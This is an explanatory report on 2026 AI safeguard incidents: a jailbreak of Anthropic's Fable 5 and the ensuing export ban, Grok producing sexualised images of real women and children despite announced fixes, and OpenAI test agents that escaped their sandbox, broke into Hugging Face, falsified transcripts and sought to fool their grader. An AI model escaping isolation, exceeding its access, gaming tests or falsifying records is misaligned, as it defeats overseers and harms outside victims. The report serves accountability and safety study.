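In the week of the launch, Amazon researchers found a way to obtain information from Fable 5 that the safeguards should have withheld. Amazon promptly told Anthropic, as Herrera and Nolan reported in *The week that changed AI* (2026). Amazon has invested at least $13 billion in Anthropic and was among the first Glasswing partners.

According to their two sources familiar with Amazon, the finding reached the Treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, partly by accident. On Thursday, June 11, Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, mentioned it to White House officials during a call scheduled about something else, and they encouraged him to take it to Bessent. Jassy did so the same day, and added that he was worried about the hacking abilities of all the leading models, including other companies' models.

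Other accounts make the contact look less accidental. A source told Politico that the government had asked Amazon for its opinion of the model. Nolan, in *How a warning from Amazon led the White House to shut down* (2026), wrote that it was unclear whether Amazon had run the tests at the government's request. Axios reported calls to officials from at least five other companies. Amazon said only that "it's not uncommon for governments to seek our counsel on potential security risks" and that it does not share the details.

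Either way, the finding reached someone with the power to act much sooner than an ordinary researcher's would have, because few people who discover a jailbreak can speak to the Treasury secretary on the same day. The National Security Agency also seems to have verified the finding. A senior White House official told Politico that it had, according to We Got This Covered.

On Friday, June 12, officials pressed Anthropic to withdraw the model. Politico's *Inside the whirlwind 24 hours* (Cai and Haslett, 2026) describes a series of tense calls with Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei. An official described begging the company "for hours". Anthropic's side told Axios that the company got a call at 1 p.m. giving it 90 minutes to take both models down because of a "national security threat", with no further details. The accounts are compatible, since the deadline may have come after hours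 of talks.

At 5:21 p.m. Anthropic received a letter from the commerce secretary, Howard Lutnick. Bloomberg News obtained a copy, and Business Standard carried its report as *Howard Lutnick's letter to Anthropic warned of curbs on top AI models*. Lutnick ordered Anthropic to obtain a licence before giving any foreign national, anywhere in the world, access to Fable 5 or Mythos 5, and threatened criminal and civil penalties. He gave no reason for the restriction, but cited laws that allow controls on civilian technology that a foreign military could use for intelligence.

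American export rules treat giving a foreigner access to controlled technology as an export, even if that person is in the United States. The ban, a licence requirement imposed after Claude Fable 5's release, therefore covered foreign customers living in America and Anthropic's own foreign employees. Anthropic had no reliable way to check users' nationality as they logged in, so by about 10 p.m. it had disabled both models for everybody.

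### What the government said

The letter gave no reasons, so this account of the government's case relies on its officials' remarks. David Sacks, an adviser to President Trump, wrote that a trusted partner of both sides had found the jailbreak and that Amodei had refused to fix it or withdraw the model. "Anthropic prioritized the continued offering of the consumer model over safety," he added, in a post that Albergotti quoted in *White House’s export limits on Anthropic linked to concerns about Chinese access* (2026). A source familiar with the government's thinking told Axios that Anthropic had dismissed the finding as isolated and was "overly confident". Lawrence's article, *Trump admin says Anthropic's 'recklessness' triggered export controls on latest AI models* (2026), takes its title from a senior official's complaint.

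These officials objected to Anthropic's reaction at least as much as to the jailbreak. By their account, Anthropic had called its safeguards robust, then disputed the importance of a failure instead of repairing it. Anthropic did tell officials that the technique was simple, that other models could do the same and that the finding revealed no flaw in its safety systems. But it could hardly have repaired a classifier in 90 minutes, so the only request it could have met by the deadline was to withdraw the model.

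The jailbreak was probably not the government's only reason. Albergotti's source said officials also suspected that a group linked to China had gained access to Mythos, although Anthropic said the White House never raised this in their talks about the jailbreak. Herrera and Nolan cite a Washington Post report that Anthropic had added about 50 organisations to a government-approved list of 111 Mythos users. The Post also reported that the National Security Agency was pushing for emergency export controls before Fable 5 came out. Anthropic was also in court with the Pentagon after refusing to let the military use its models for autonomous weapons or mass domestic surveillance, but Sacks denied that this dispute played any part.

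The order is therefore poor evidence of how the government would treat a similar finding about another company's model. An official told Axios that no other model on the market posed the same threat, because none exceeded the level of Mythos. The official added that future models at that level would have to go through the administration first. Charlie Bullock, a lawyer at the research group LawAI, told Herrera and Nolan that the letter was on "very shaky legal ground", since Congress had not written the export laws for publicly accessible AI systems.

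Anthropic's technical staff went to Washington over the weekend for talks, which had stalled by Tuesday, June 16. According to press accounts, officials wanted safeguards that nobody could bypass, which many security experts think is impossible with current methods. Two days later, Politico reported that the two sides were working on a deal that would include a way to judge which jailbreaks are dangerous.

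On June 26 the government allowed Anthropic to restore Mythos 5 to a set of American organisations, which Infosecurity Magazine, in *Anthropic's Fable 5 and Mythos 5 Are Back with New Security Guardrails*, said operate and defend critical infrastructure. Mythos 5, the version with fewer safeguards, came back first because its users had been selected. The government lifted the controls on both models on June 30, and Fable 5 returned to the public the next day.

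### Did the safeguards fail?

*Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), published on June 30, is Anthropic's fullest account of the finding. Amazon's researchers had got the model to identify a number of vulnerabilities and to write code showing how to exploit one of them. Anthropic then tested other models on the same material and found that several less capable ones, including its own Opus 4.8, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and the Chinese model Kimi K2.7, could identify the same vulnerabilities. All eight models it tested on the exploit could reproduce it, including the small Claude Haiku 4.5.

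On this evidence, the jailbreak gave an attacker nothing that was not already available elsewhere. Anthropic explained the failure by what it calls a safety margin, meaning that its classifiers block many requests that are probably harmless as well as dangerous ones. It had made this margin larger for Fable 5 than for any earlier model. A minor jailbreak gets requests within this margin past the classifiers, but not dangerous ones, and Anthropic placed every jailbreak of Fable 5 reported so far in this category.

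Katie Moussouris, who runs the security company Luta Security, read Amazon's report and largely agreed. She told Axios that the government's reaction seemed "way out of line" with the report's contents, and that defenders need AI models to do exactly this kind of work. Her opinion is some of the best outside evidence on the report, although Anthropic had shown her the report.

Anthropic did not report how many attempts each model in its comparison needed or how much guidance each received. A model may find a flaw when somebody has already chosen the right program for it to inspect, and still be much worse at finding new ones. On June 12, Anthropic had described "a small number of previously known, minor vulnerabilities". It mentioned the exploit only in the later post.

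The order in which Anthropic published its explanations allows a less favourable reading. At launch, it said that its safeguards were deliberately cautious and would block some harmless requests, but the announcement did not specify which cybersecurity tasks they had to block and which they merely happened to block. Anthropic published a detailed list only after the model's return, so a reader in June could not have known that some successful bypasses would count as harmless, or which ones. When a developer defines the boundary in detail only after a failure, outsiders can't tell whether the failure was really harmless or the developer chose the boundary to make it count as harmless.

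The list has four categories:

| Category | Examples | What the classifiers should do |
|---|---|---|
| Prohibited use | Ransomware, sabotage of power or water systems | Block all of it |
| High-risk dual use | Developing exploits, breaking into systems as a test | Block it until Anthropic can better verify who is asking |
| Low-risk dual use | Finding vulnerabilities that other tools can already find | Allow many requests, but block a large fraction as a safety margin |
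| Benign use | Secure programming, repairing known flaws | Allow it, apart from mistakes |

The vulnerabilities in Amazon's report fit the low-risk category if other models could find them. The exploit is harder to place there, because exploit development is on the high-risk list and Anthropic wrote that it blocks the automatic generation of exploits. Unless a simple demonstration counts as something less than exploit development, the classifiers let through a kind of output that Anthropic had designed them to stop. Even Haiku could write the same code, which is a good reason to think that the failure did little harm but does not show that the safeguard worked.

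The finding did not refute the claim about universal jailbreaks, which are much broader, but it showed how far that claim fell short of establishing that the model was "safe for general use". That headline claim gave customers and officials reason to expect that the safeguards would hold, while the tests with published results mostly looked for the safeguards' complete collapse or for failures on single requests. Whether this was an overstatement depends on what Anthropic knew about narrow jailbreaks in early June, and the announcement gives no estimate of how common they were.

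In another claimed failure, a hacker announced a jailbreak of Fable 5 soon after launch, and Anthropic replied that it was not a real one, as SecurityWeek reported in *Anthropic Disputes Fable 5 AI Jailbreak*. Whether a safeguard has failed can depend on how "jailbreak" is defined.

### The new classifier

Anthropic had maintained that the finding was minor, but it worked with the government to train a new classifier to block the technique Amazon had described. It reported that the classifier does so in "over 99% of cases", and said that in the remaining cases the model may give information too sparse to help an attacker.

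The figure covers only Amazon's technique, not all jailbreaks or all harmful requests. The earlier calculation of how often a 99% filter fails over repeated attempts therefore applies only to an attacker who keeps using that technique, and only if the attempts are independent. Anthropic did not say how many cases it tried or how much they differed from the original.

The repair may also have changed little in practice. A blocked request goes to Opus 4.8, a weaker model that can find the same vulnerabilities, according to Anthropic's tests. The user may therefore get much the same help unless the safeguards on Opus stop the request. If Anthropic is right about the finding, the new classifier mainly removed an obstacle to the government's consent.

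Anthropic acknowledged that the classifier flags harmless requests more often in routine programming and debugging, which blocks users' work, but did not say how much more often. At launch, the safeguards had triggered in fewer than 5% of sessions on average, and examples of oversensitive filters were already spreading online, according to *Claude Fable 5 and new AI safety fables* from Interconnects.

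Small increases in the rate of wrongly flagged requests matter because nearly all requests are harmless. Suppose that one request in 10,000 is harmful and that a stricter filter wrongly flags one more harmless request in every hundred. Even if the filter catches every harmful request, it will stop about 100 additional harmless requests for each harmful one.

Anthropic cited the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the Commerce Department office that tests AI models, as independent support. It wrote that CAISI's researchers had tested both the old and the new safeguards and "agree that they are extraordinarily strong". Infosecurity Magazine repeated the phrase as CAISI's description, but the magazine's source was Anthropic's post. Without a report from CAISI, readers cannot know what the researchers tested, how long they took or whether they had reservations. The Center for AI Safety,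 a research group, noted in *AISN #75* that officials had reportedly told CAISI, within days of the June executive order, to stop publishing its evaluations.

If Anthropic reported the verdict correctly, government researchers considered the original safeguards extraordinarily strong, yet their own department banned the model because of a flaw in them. One possible explanation is that the researchers formed this view only during the talks after the ban. Another is that Lutnick and the researchers applied different standards, since a safeguard can be stronger than all its rivals and still fail in some cases.

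### A scale for jailbreaks

Much of the argument in June was about whether one jailbreak was serious, and neither side had an agreed way to measure that. After the model's return, Anthropic published an early draft of a Cyber Jailbreak Severity (CJS) scale, which it is developing with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and other Glasswing partners. An assessor scores each jailbreak on four axes:

| Axis | Low score | High score |
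|---|---|---|
| Capability gain: how far the jailbreak takes an attacker beyond existing tools | Widely available tools can do the same | The model works at an expert's level or greatly speeds experts up |
| Breadth: how many targets or tasks the technique works on | It works on a single vulnerability | It works on many targets or kinds of attack |
| Ease of weaponisation: how much effort turns the technique into an attack | The attacker needs skilled prompting and many retries | It works on the first or second try |
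| Discoverability: how easily an attacker can get hold of the technique | It takes months of specialist work, or a trusted finder keeps it secret | It is already public |

The sum gives one of five levels. The lowest, CJS-0, is for "informational" findings. The others rise from low (CJS-1) through medium and high to critical (CJS-4). Anthropic intends each level to be several times more serious than the one below. If the capability gain is zero, scoring stops and the jailbreak is CJS-0, however broad, easy or well known it is.

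Assessors may not set the final level below the one the sum gives, but they may raise it if they think the formula understates the danger, for example because the model has revealed a critical flaw in widely used software, no repair is likely soon, or the jailbreak is worse in combination with others. This stops a developer from explaining away an embarrassing score. The developer can still influence the result earlier, when somebody decides which existing tools to compare the model with.

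Anthropic illustrates why that comparison matters with Log4Shell, a severe vulnerability in widely used software that became public in December 2021. If a jailbroken model had found it that month, when no other tool could, the capability gain and the severity would both have been high. A model that finds the same flaw today scores zero, because every scanner already detects it. Severity can therefore still fall over time despite the rule against lowering a score, because a new assessment starts from a new baseline.

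Scoring a jailbreak against this baseline makes sense for a decision about a single model, because recalling the model achieves little if attackers can get the same help elsewhere. But the baseline includes other companies' AI models as well as scanners and patches. In June Anthropic expected many rivals to have models of the Mythos class within six to 12 months, and warned that they might release them without safeguards against misuse. If that happened, attackers would be better equipped, but a jailbreak of Anthropic's own model would score lower, so Anthropic could more easily claim that the model had no severe jailbreaks.

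Amazon's finding scores CJS-0 on the scale if assessors accept that other models could do everything in the report, because the capability gain is then zero. This matches the answer Anthropic gave in June. Officials who rejected the comparison with other models would reach a different score using the same formula.

It is therefore crucial who does the scoring, but the draft does not say. Anthropic is likely to make the first assessment, because it has opened a programme for Fable 5 on HackerOne, a website where outsiders report security flaws to companies, and reviews the reports itself. It has promised to notify the government of "significant" jailbreaks and to share the new safeguards for independent testing. Officials might never learn of a jailbreak that Anthropic scores as insignificant.

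The other companies drafting the scale are not fully independent either, because the Glasswing partners rely on Anthropic for access to Mythos. CAISI could check the scores, but the public would learn the result only if CAISI were allowed to publish it.

Anthropic's one firm commitment tied to the scale is to begin temporary countermeasures against the most severe jailbreaks, such as one that attackers are already using against banks or power grids, as soon as it confirms their severity. It is also setting up a team to watch the main reporting channels around the clock. The draft does not set a level at which a developer must withdraw a model or the government may order its withdrawal, which was the question in dispute on June 12.

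### The boundary in Fable 5.1

On September 1 Anthropic released Fable 5.1 and began allowing everyone to use the model to find vulnerabilities in source code, the code programmers write. The classifiers still block searches for vulnerabilities in compiled programs, the form computers run, because attackers often have no access to the source code. Anthropic reported fewer wrongly blocked requests than with Fable 5 at launch, but more than with Claude Opus 5, another of its models.

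If Anthropic described their report correctly, Amazon's researchers had gotten Fable 5 to identify vulnerabilities in source code, so part of what counted as a bypass in June had become a permitted use by September. This fits Anthropic's view that the work was mostly defensive. It also means that failure rates for Fable 5 and Fable 5.1 would not be comparable, because some answers that counted as failures for Fable 5 are allowed for Fable 5.1.

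Anthropic also changed the wording of its central claim. It had said that no tester had found a universal jailbreak for Fable 5, but for Fable 5.1 it wrote that it had "not found evidence of a critical severity jailbreak". Critical is the highest of the five severity levels, so the claim would still be true if someone had found a high-severity jailbreak.

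## Grok's image editing: announced fixes and outside tests

In late December 2025, large numbers of people on Elon Musk's social network X were asking Grok, a chatbot made by his company xAI, to undress people in photographs. Grok has an account on X, and the altered pictures of women and children appeared there publicly. The companies announced restrictions on January 9 and January 14, 2026, but after each announcement, some version of Grok still made such images. Anyone who used X could see this failure, unlike the flaw in Claude Fable 5, which took researchers at Amazon to find. Three countries soon blocked Grok. Britain and the European Union opened investigations of X in January, and both were still open in the autumn.

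### What X had claimed before January

xAI had not sold Grok as a cautious product. In the summer of 2025 it introduced an image generator with a "spicy mode" for adult content, as Desmarais (2026), in *Elon Musk’s Grok still being used to generate explicit images*, recounts. But X had made formal claims about its safeguards to a regulator. Under the EU's Digital Services Act (DSA), the largest online platforms must report every year on the risks their services create and how they control them.

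Vergnolle (2026), in *Grok is a Make-or-Break Test for the EU’s Digital Services Act*, examined X's three reports, none of which mentioned Grok. In one, X called child sexual abuse material a "highly adversarial area", but concluded that it was managing the risk and classed the spread of such material as a "low risk item".

That rating may have been fair for a network where people only post pictures, but wrong for one with a built-in tool for making them. Whether it was an overstatement depends partly on whether X had to include Grok. Vergnolle argues that it did, because Grok is either part of X's service or a related system. She also cites internal documents, reported by the Washington Post, indicating that Grok's safety team had two or three people for most of 2025.

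X did not need anyone's approval to add the image tools. The European Commission's *Commission investigates Grok and X's recommender systems under the Digital Services Act* (2026) describes a duty to send the Commission a risk assessment before deploying features that critically change a platform's risks, but this is only a duty to report. According to Heise's *Sexual deepfakes from Grok on X*, X carried out no such assessment before it built Grok into the platform.

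### How large the failure was

The website 404 Media reported in May 2025 that Grok would remove women's clothes in pictures on X. X first restricted the tool eight months later, after the volume of such images rose in late December.

AI Forensics, a non-profit in Paris, studied 50,000 posts that mentioned Grok between December 25 and January 1. Computer Weekly's *Ofcom begins investigation of explicit image generation on Grok* (2026) reports that 53% of the images Grok had made showed people in "minimal attire", and that four fifths of those people appeared to be women. About 2% of the images showed someone who looked 18 or younger according to Google's Gemini model, which can misjudge age.

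The study measured a share of the images Grok made, so it does not show what share of requests Grok refused. The total matters more to the people in the pictures. The Decoder's *European Commission opens new investigation into X over Grok* reports at least 1.8 million sexualised images of women in nine days, or about 8,300 an hour, citing the New York Times and the Center for Countering Digital Hate, a campaign group. A separate count on January 5 and 6 gave 6,700 an hour, which is close for estimates of this kind. Vergnolle, citing the same group, reports at least 23,000 images of child sexual abuse.

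### Two announcements

xAI first spoke of an "isolated" lapse and said that it was urgently fixing "lapses in safeguards", according to Malwarebytes' *Grok continues producing sexualized images after promised fixes* (2026). On January 5, an X spokesperson told the Guardian that X removes illegal content and suspends the accounts responsible, and that people who made illegal content with Grok would face the same consequences as people who uploaded it. This safeguard works only after an image exists.

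The first restriction came on Friday, January 9, when Grok's account began answering requests with "Image generation and editing are currently limited to paying subscribers" (quoted in Nolan, 2026). According to DW, xAI said the aim was to keep anonymous users from abusing the tool. Subscribers are easier to identify, so the limit could have deterred some people, but subscribers could still make the images. Bloomberg's *XAI Limits Grok Images After Uproar Over Sexualized Content* (2026) noted that the separate Grok app still made pictures for non-paying users, and X's "Edit image" button also remained open to everyone.

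On January 14, X's safety team went further and said it had introduced "technological measures to prevent the Grok account from allowing the editing" of pictures of real people in revealing clothing, and that these measures applied to subscribers too. It said it would also block users from generating images of real people in bikinis or underwear "in those jurisdictions where it's illegal".

| Version of Grok | After January 9 | Announced on January 14 |
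|---|---|---|
| Public account on X | Images for paying subscribers only | Nobody can edit real people into revealing clothing; nobody can generate such images where they are illegal |
| Grok's tools inside X | "Edit image" still open to everyone | Nobody can generate such images where they are illegal |
| Separate app and website | Still open, without payment | Not mentioned |

Many people thought the announcement promised more than it did. Storey's *Ofcom welcomes Grok changes but confirms investigation into Musk's AI will continue* reported that X had confirmed Grok could no longer undress pictures of real people. The British prime minister, Keir Starmer, welcomed the news that X was "now acting to ensure full compliance with UK law". But X had promised a worldwide ban for only one account. The second promise depended on each country's law, and users could get around it by appearing to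 be in another country. X did not correct the misunderstanding by saying which versions of Grok would stay the same.

That same day, Musk wrote that he was "not aware of any naked underage images generated by Grok. Literally zero." Most of the complaints were about children in scant clothing, which his statement does not cover. But a week earlier, Wired had published an analysis by AI Forensics of 800 pieces of content recovered from Grok's app and website. Almost a tenth appeared to show very young people in photorealistic sexual scenes. Musk may not have read the analysis, but his company had reason by then to check whether Grok was generating such images.

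### What the tests found

The Washington Times (2026) wrote on January 15 that, according to several reports, the new block was not yet working. A delay in installing it could explain this. Reporters from the Guardian tested the separate app, Grok Imagine, with photographs of fully clothed women. According to LBC, Grok put the women in bikinis and went beyond the request by making short videos of them undressing. This contradicted what Starmer and much of the press thought X had announced, though not the announcement itself, which had not mentioned the app.

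CBS News reported on January 26 that verified X users, as well as users of the app and the website, could still make such images. X's central claim was false if the X users did so through Grok's public account. If they used the other tools inside X, the claim may have been true but of little help to the people in the photographs.

Reuters ran the most systematic test. In *Despite new curbs, Elon Musk’s Grok at times produces sexualized images* (February 3, 2026), nine reporters describe giving Grok a series of prompts after the January restrictions. Malwarebytes puts the number of prompts in the dozens. According to The Independent's *Grok generates sexualised images even when told subjects don’t consent*, Grok continued to make sexualised images even when the reporters warned that the person had not consented, and in some cases when they said the person was a victim of abuse. Because Grok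 reads text, these warnings gave it the information it needed to refuse.

Reuters also found that Grok's public account no longer produced "the same flood of sexualized imagery", according to *Grok still produces sexualized images*, the Irish Examiner's copy of the report. The restriction had therefore had some effect on the account that X had named, but the failures had moved to places where fewer people would see them.

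A few dozen prompts are enough to show that a safeguard fails. If it lets through one in ten prohibited requests, at least one of 30 independent attempts will get through about 96% of the time. But 30 attempts are too few to show that a repair works well, and they give little evidence of how often ordinary users get past the safeguard, because the reporters chose the prompts.

In another widely reported analysis, cited by Desmarais, a think tank found that an overwhelming majority of the content users made with Grok in mid-January showed nudity or sexual activity. This is weaker evidence than it looks. xAI offered a mode for adult content, so some of this may have been intended use, and the figure does not separate invented people from real ones who had not consented.

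xAI answered many journalists with an automatic message, "Legacy Media Lies". It did not need to explain individual results, because the reporters had no authority over it. By March 19 it had restricted Grok Imagine to subscribers on the app and website as well. In June, Wired reported that Grok was still hosting sexualised deepfakes of famous women.

### Three countries block Grok

Indonesia, Malaysia and the Philippines blocked Grok before any investigation had established what went wrong. Their authorities could also lift the blocks, so for a few weeks Grok could operate in these countries only with government consent.

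| Country | Block | Access restored | Stated ground for restoring it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Indonesia | January 10 | February 1 | The government permitted Grok to resume service |
| Malaysia | January 11 | January 23 | X said that it had added safety measures |
| Philippines | January 16 | January 21 | xAI undertook to remove certain tools, for the sake of child safety |

Malaysia and the Philippines restored access on the basis of the company's new claims about safeguards. It is unclear whether officials in any of the three countries tested the measures first, though they could have done so in an afternoon using the reporters' method. Indonesia restored access two days before Reuters published its results, and the other two had done so earlier. The Reuters test shows that an announcement by X was not enough to rely on, but it does not prove that the assurances were false, because Grok may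 have behaved differently in these countries, where X could apply its local block.

Japan's government had the evidence, but the country's AI law contains no penalties. The Cabinet Office summoned X's Japanese subsidiary on January 9 and gave it written questions. A week later, the minister responsible said that X had not replied. The government could threaten only to issue advice, called "administrative guidance".

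Apple and Google could have removed the Grok and X apps from their stores without waiting for any government. Three American senators and a campaign called Get Grok Gone asked them to, citing the stores' rules against such material. xAI was still offering its mobile app in March.

### The investigations

Ofcom, which enforces Britain's Online Safety Act, moved quickly at first. It contacted X on January 5, gave it until January 9 to reply and opened a formal investigation on January 12. It welcomed the January 14 restrictions but kept the case open to find out "what went wrong".

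To win that case, Ofcom has to show that X breached its duties under the Act, which requires a platform to assess the risk of illegal content properly, take proportionate measures against it and remove it swiftly. Showing that Grok made illegal images is not enough. The evidence of whether X met those duties is in its files, and Ofcom has been using its formal powers to obtain it. The maximum fine is £18 million or 10% of worldwide revenue, whichever is greater. In the most serious cases, a court could order internet providers to block the site.

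Ofcom had issued no provisional finding by October 14, when it last updated its *Investigation into X Internet Unlimited Company* (2026). It had narrowed the case to illegal content and set aside X's duties to protect children from legal pornography, without deciding whether X had met them. During the investigation, it found that some accounts of unverified age could access pornography on X under certain conditions, and X fixed this immediately. In that document, Ofcom credits only this fix to its investigation, and the fix was not directly related to the reports about Grok.

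In January 2026, the European Commission ordered X to preserve its internal documents on Grok until the end of the year, European Newsroom reported. The Commission opened its investigation on January 26, and on December 3, 2026, Vergnolle described the case as still undecided. In a separate case, the Commission fined X €120 million in December 2025 over its blue checkmarks, which regulators said could expose users to scams. That investigation took two years. If the Grok case takes as long, a decision will come in early 2028. *EU vows to defend its stand against X* (Cook and Chan, 2026) reports that X is asking a European court to annul the fine and that the US Justice Department has applied to support X.

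According to inSüdthüringen's *Soziale Medien*, the Commission has made 20 preliminary findings under the DSA and fined three companies, across all platforms. The Commission tells critics that its decisions must hold up in court and that it wants better services rather than fines for their own sake. The need to hold up in court is a good reason for care, but the aim of better services fits this case poorly, because X made its main fix twelve days before the Commission opened its investigation.

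In the United States, California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, announced on January 14 that he was investigating whether xAI had broken state law. On January 23, 35 state attorneys general called on the company to stop Grok from making sexual deepfakes. In March, three teenagers from Tennessee sued xAI, and the city of Baltimore sued it under consumer-protection law. In France, police searched X's Paris offices on February 3, and Musk did not appear when prosecutors summoned him in April. Ireland's data-protection authority has also opened an inquiry. Canada's privacy commissioner found in June that Grok's image generation had violated Canadian privacy law.

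### Why the evidence moved faster than the decisions

People noticed and confirmed this failure in almost no time. Victims and bystanders saw the images on a public network, so nobody needed the developer's logs to spot a pattern. A reporter could repeat the test on an ordinary account, and it did not take an expert to judge whether the result was dangerous, as it did with the code in Amazon's report on Fable 5. Officials who already had powers over websites or illegal images could also use the finding without understanding how Grok works.

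These advantages helped most with emergency measures, because the images provided the evidence of a current problem that a block requires. A fine requires evidence of what the company knew, which risks it assessed and whether its precautions were reasonable, and running more test prompts can't provide that.

The regulators also had limited powers over Grok itself. Heise points out that the Commission could not act directly against AI systems such as Grok, because the EU's AI Act was not yet fully in force, and could reach Grok only through its connection with X. Digital Watch's *Ofcom expands scrutiny of X over Grok deepfake concerns* reports that Britain's Online Safety Act covers a chatbot only if it lets users interact with each other, searches the web or produces pornography. Ofcom therefore had to consider separately whether xAI, as the provider of Grok, might have broken the Act. The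 regulators had the clearest authority over Grok's public account on X, which X had largely repaired, and less clear authority over the separate app, which the January announcement left out.

Since December 2, 2026, EU law has barred providers from putting AI systems of this kind on the European market without "adequate technical safeguards to prevent the creation of such material", as The Journal's *EU ban on AI apps that can generate fake nude images* explains. Fines can reach €35 million or 7% of worldwide turnover, and victims can complain to the authorities or go to court, according to The Brussels Times' *EU bans non-consensual AI-generated nudes amid gender violence pushback* (2026). Vergnolle doubts that Europe needed another prohibition when it had not yet enforced its existing rules.

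The ban makes working safeguards a legal condition of sale, which they were not when xAI released its image generator. But a provider does not have to prove beforehand that its safeguards work. It will still decide for itself whether they are adequate, and an authority that disagrees will have to show why. The Commission's draft guidelines on how the ban applies are open for comment until January 8, 2027.

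## The OpenAI agents that broke into Hugging Face

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing internally escaped their isolated environment and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a site for sharing AI models. OpenAI never intended to release the model behind most of the attack, so a check before public release would not have covered it. But OpenAI had already deployed the model internally to a small number of researchers.

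### Isolation as the main safeguard

The agents were taking ExploitGym, a test of whether a model can turn a known software flaw into a working attack. Each agent has to break into a target program and retrieve hidden data, called a flag, as proof. OpenAI uses the results to decide which safeguards a model needs before release. To measure the models' full ability, it ran the test without the classifiers that block customers from doing dangerous cybersecurity work. Its monitoring of the models' reasoning did not cover the test either. OpenAI was relying only on isolation and whatever restraint the models had learned in training.

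OpenAI's internal safeguard claim was that agents in the sandbox could not reach the open internet or communicate with each other. According to OpenAI's blog post *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), the company had tested and validated the sandbox. But agents sometimes need to install software, so OpenAI deliberately let them fetch it from an internal package store, which had internet access. OpenAI's staff decided whether the tests could run and needed nobody else's approval.

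### Warnings from May to July

OpenAI's August 26 technical report traces the escape to the spring. On May 12, an agent in a training run could not find a file it needed and left a note in the package store asking other agents for it. Other agents found such notes and added their own, which turned the store into a message board. By May 26, agents had also used the store to reach the internet. OpenAI's staff noticed parts of this well before the attack.

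| Date | What staff noticed | What followed |
|---|---|---|
| Late May | An internal team saw an agent using the message board, and agents reaching the internet against the rules | The leaders who handled the July 5 incident did not know about the message board |
| June 27 | A security tool flagged agents scanning the research network, and responders traced this to an ExploitGym run that was using the store as a message board | On-call staff advised that the run did not have to stop |
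| July 5 | After the store crashed, responders found that agents had taken administrator control of it | OpenAI rebuilt the store, closed the holes it knew of and resumed cybersecurity tests on July 7 |

Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) describes this as a failure to act on several warnings. OpenAI largely agrees, though its technical report says some early signals "could have triggered an earlier response", while its blog post says they "should have". The June 27 alert is the most damaging of the three because it gave staff a chance to stop a run that was already out of bounds. The alert appears in the body of the technical report but in neither of OpenAI's two timelines.

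On June 27, responders had verified what the agents were doing, and OpenAI had the power to stop them. The on-call staff did not see a sufficient reason to do so, perhaps because the agents were taking a hacking test, where hacking is expected.

The repair in early July closed a hole and, as a side effect, wiped the messages, but it did not change the model's learned behavior. The main model had trained during the weeks when agents had the message board and access to the internet. Agents reached the internet again on July 8, less than two days after the rebuilt store came online. That same day, agents running the main model set up a new message board in the store.

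### The attack and its discovery

On July 10, an agent found 14 working Hugging Face user credentials exposed on the internet and posted them for the other agents. On July 11, agents used these and previously unknown flaws in Hugging Face's software to run their own commands on its servers. By July 13, they had run commands on 41 production servers, collected more credentials and downloaded four private code repositories.

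Hugging Face shut the agents out on July 13 and disclosed the intrusion on July 16. The next day, OpenAI contacted Hugging Face as a customer to ask whether the incident had affected OpenAI's data. On July 19, one of OpenAI's security tools flagged unusual account activity by agents that were attacking OpenAI's own network. About five and a half hours later, staff began to stop the ExploitGym runs. The attack on Hugging Face had ended six days earlier without prompting any response from OpenAI.

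On July 20, OpenAI's responders found Hugging Face credentials among files the agents had stored outside the company. When they asked Hugging Face about them, they learned that it had already replaced two of the credentials after its own investigation. OpenAI (2026) publicly disclosed its part in the attack on July 21. Whether OpenAI also had to report the incident to a government is a separate legal question.

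Hugging Face could lock the agents out of its servers, but only OpenAI could stop the models. OpenAI began to do so 11 days after the models had regained internet access.

### Two reports on one day

METR and Redwood Research, another AI safety organisation, published a joint report on August 26, so there are two accounts of the incident rather than three. Two METR employees and Redwood's chief scientist, Ryan Greenblatt, did the work for METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026).

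| | OpenAI | METR and Redwood Research |
|---|---|---|
| Access | Its own systems, logs and staff | Six days at OpenAI's offices, and conversations with nine researchers |
| Material | Records of the attack, plus reasoning and actions from millions of training and test runs | About 1,300 transcripts of agents' work, and more than 70,000 messages and files |
| Period | April to July | Mostly July 7 to 13 |
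| Outside support | CrowdStrike, a security company, checked key findings | Free use of OpenAI's models, but no payment |
| Control of the text | OpenAI | OpenAI could remove any information that was not public |

The investigators had planned to spend two days at OpenAI. On that first visit they received about 285 transcripts, which OpenAI had selected by searching for signs of the intrusion. On a second visit they found that these covered only a minority of the agents' activity, and OpenAI's own check put the share at roughly 30%. For the third visit OpenAI supplied a much fuller set. The investigators drew 100 messages at random and traced 99 to an agent in the new set.

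On that third visit, the investigators also found that agents had falsified parts of some transcripts. If the investigation had ended after two days as planned, its readers would not have learned this. OpenAI deserves some credit for inviting the investigators back, but the episode shows how much outside investigators' findings can depend on which records the developer hands over.

Many of the transcripts were millions of words or word fragments long, so the investigators had AI agents read most of them. These reviewing agents ran on GPT-5.6 Sol, an OpenAI model that also powered about 5% of the agents involved in the attack. The investigators caught it making mistakes and adopting the point of view of the agents it was reviewing. They did not notice it lying, but could not rule out that it had.

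OpenAI and the investigators had agreed on seven questions about what the agents did and why. The questions did not cover how well the safeguards worked, how far the breach extended, how the behaviour arose in training, or whether OpenAI's repairs would work. The investigators could not run the main model, and they did not see OpenAI's report before it came out. They also disclosed that their worry about discouraging other companies from inviting investigators had affected judgement calls during drafting and editing, though they stand by their conclusions. According to The Decoder, METR thinks a full investigation, including the causes in training and the planned countermeasures, could take weeks or months.

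### Where the accounts differ

METR counted roughly 1,200 agents on the message board, and about 700 of them joined the attack. OpenAI's technical report explains the attack mainly as an attempt to steal answers to the test. Fortune (2026) had given the same explanation in July, when it reported on Hugging Face's investigation.

METR concluded that most of the attackers were searching Hugging Face for details of an automated grader so that they could fool it. Within hours of setting up the board, the agents had found a way to calculate the flag for any task. But they had read the published paper on ExploitGym and inferred that the grader would also check how they had obtained the flag. An AI system sorted the reasoning of 100 agents that joined when the attack was growing fastest, and judged that about 60 mainly wanted to understand the grader and about 30 mainly wanted solutions or other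 agents' records. The investigators had no time to check this sorting carefully, and most of the 100 expressed both motives. OpenAI's blog post gives the grader more weight than its technical report does, so OpenAI's disagreement with METR is partly one of emphasis.

OpenAI's version of the grader did not check how an agent had obtained the flag. An agent could have received full marks by submitting the calculated flag, so the attack could not have improved any agent's score. For the same reason, the test could not distinguish an agent that had exploited the flaw from one that had cheated, although OpenAI uses such tests to decide how strong a model's safeguards must be.

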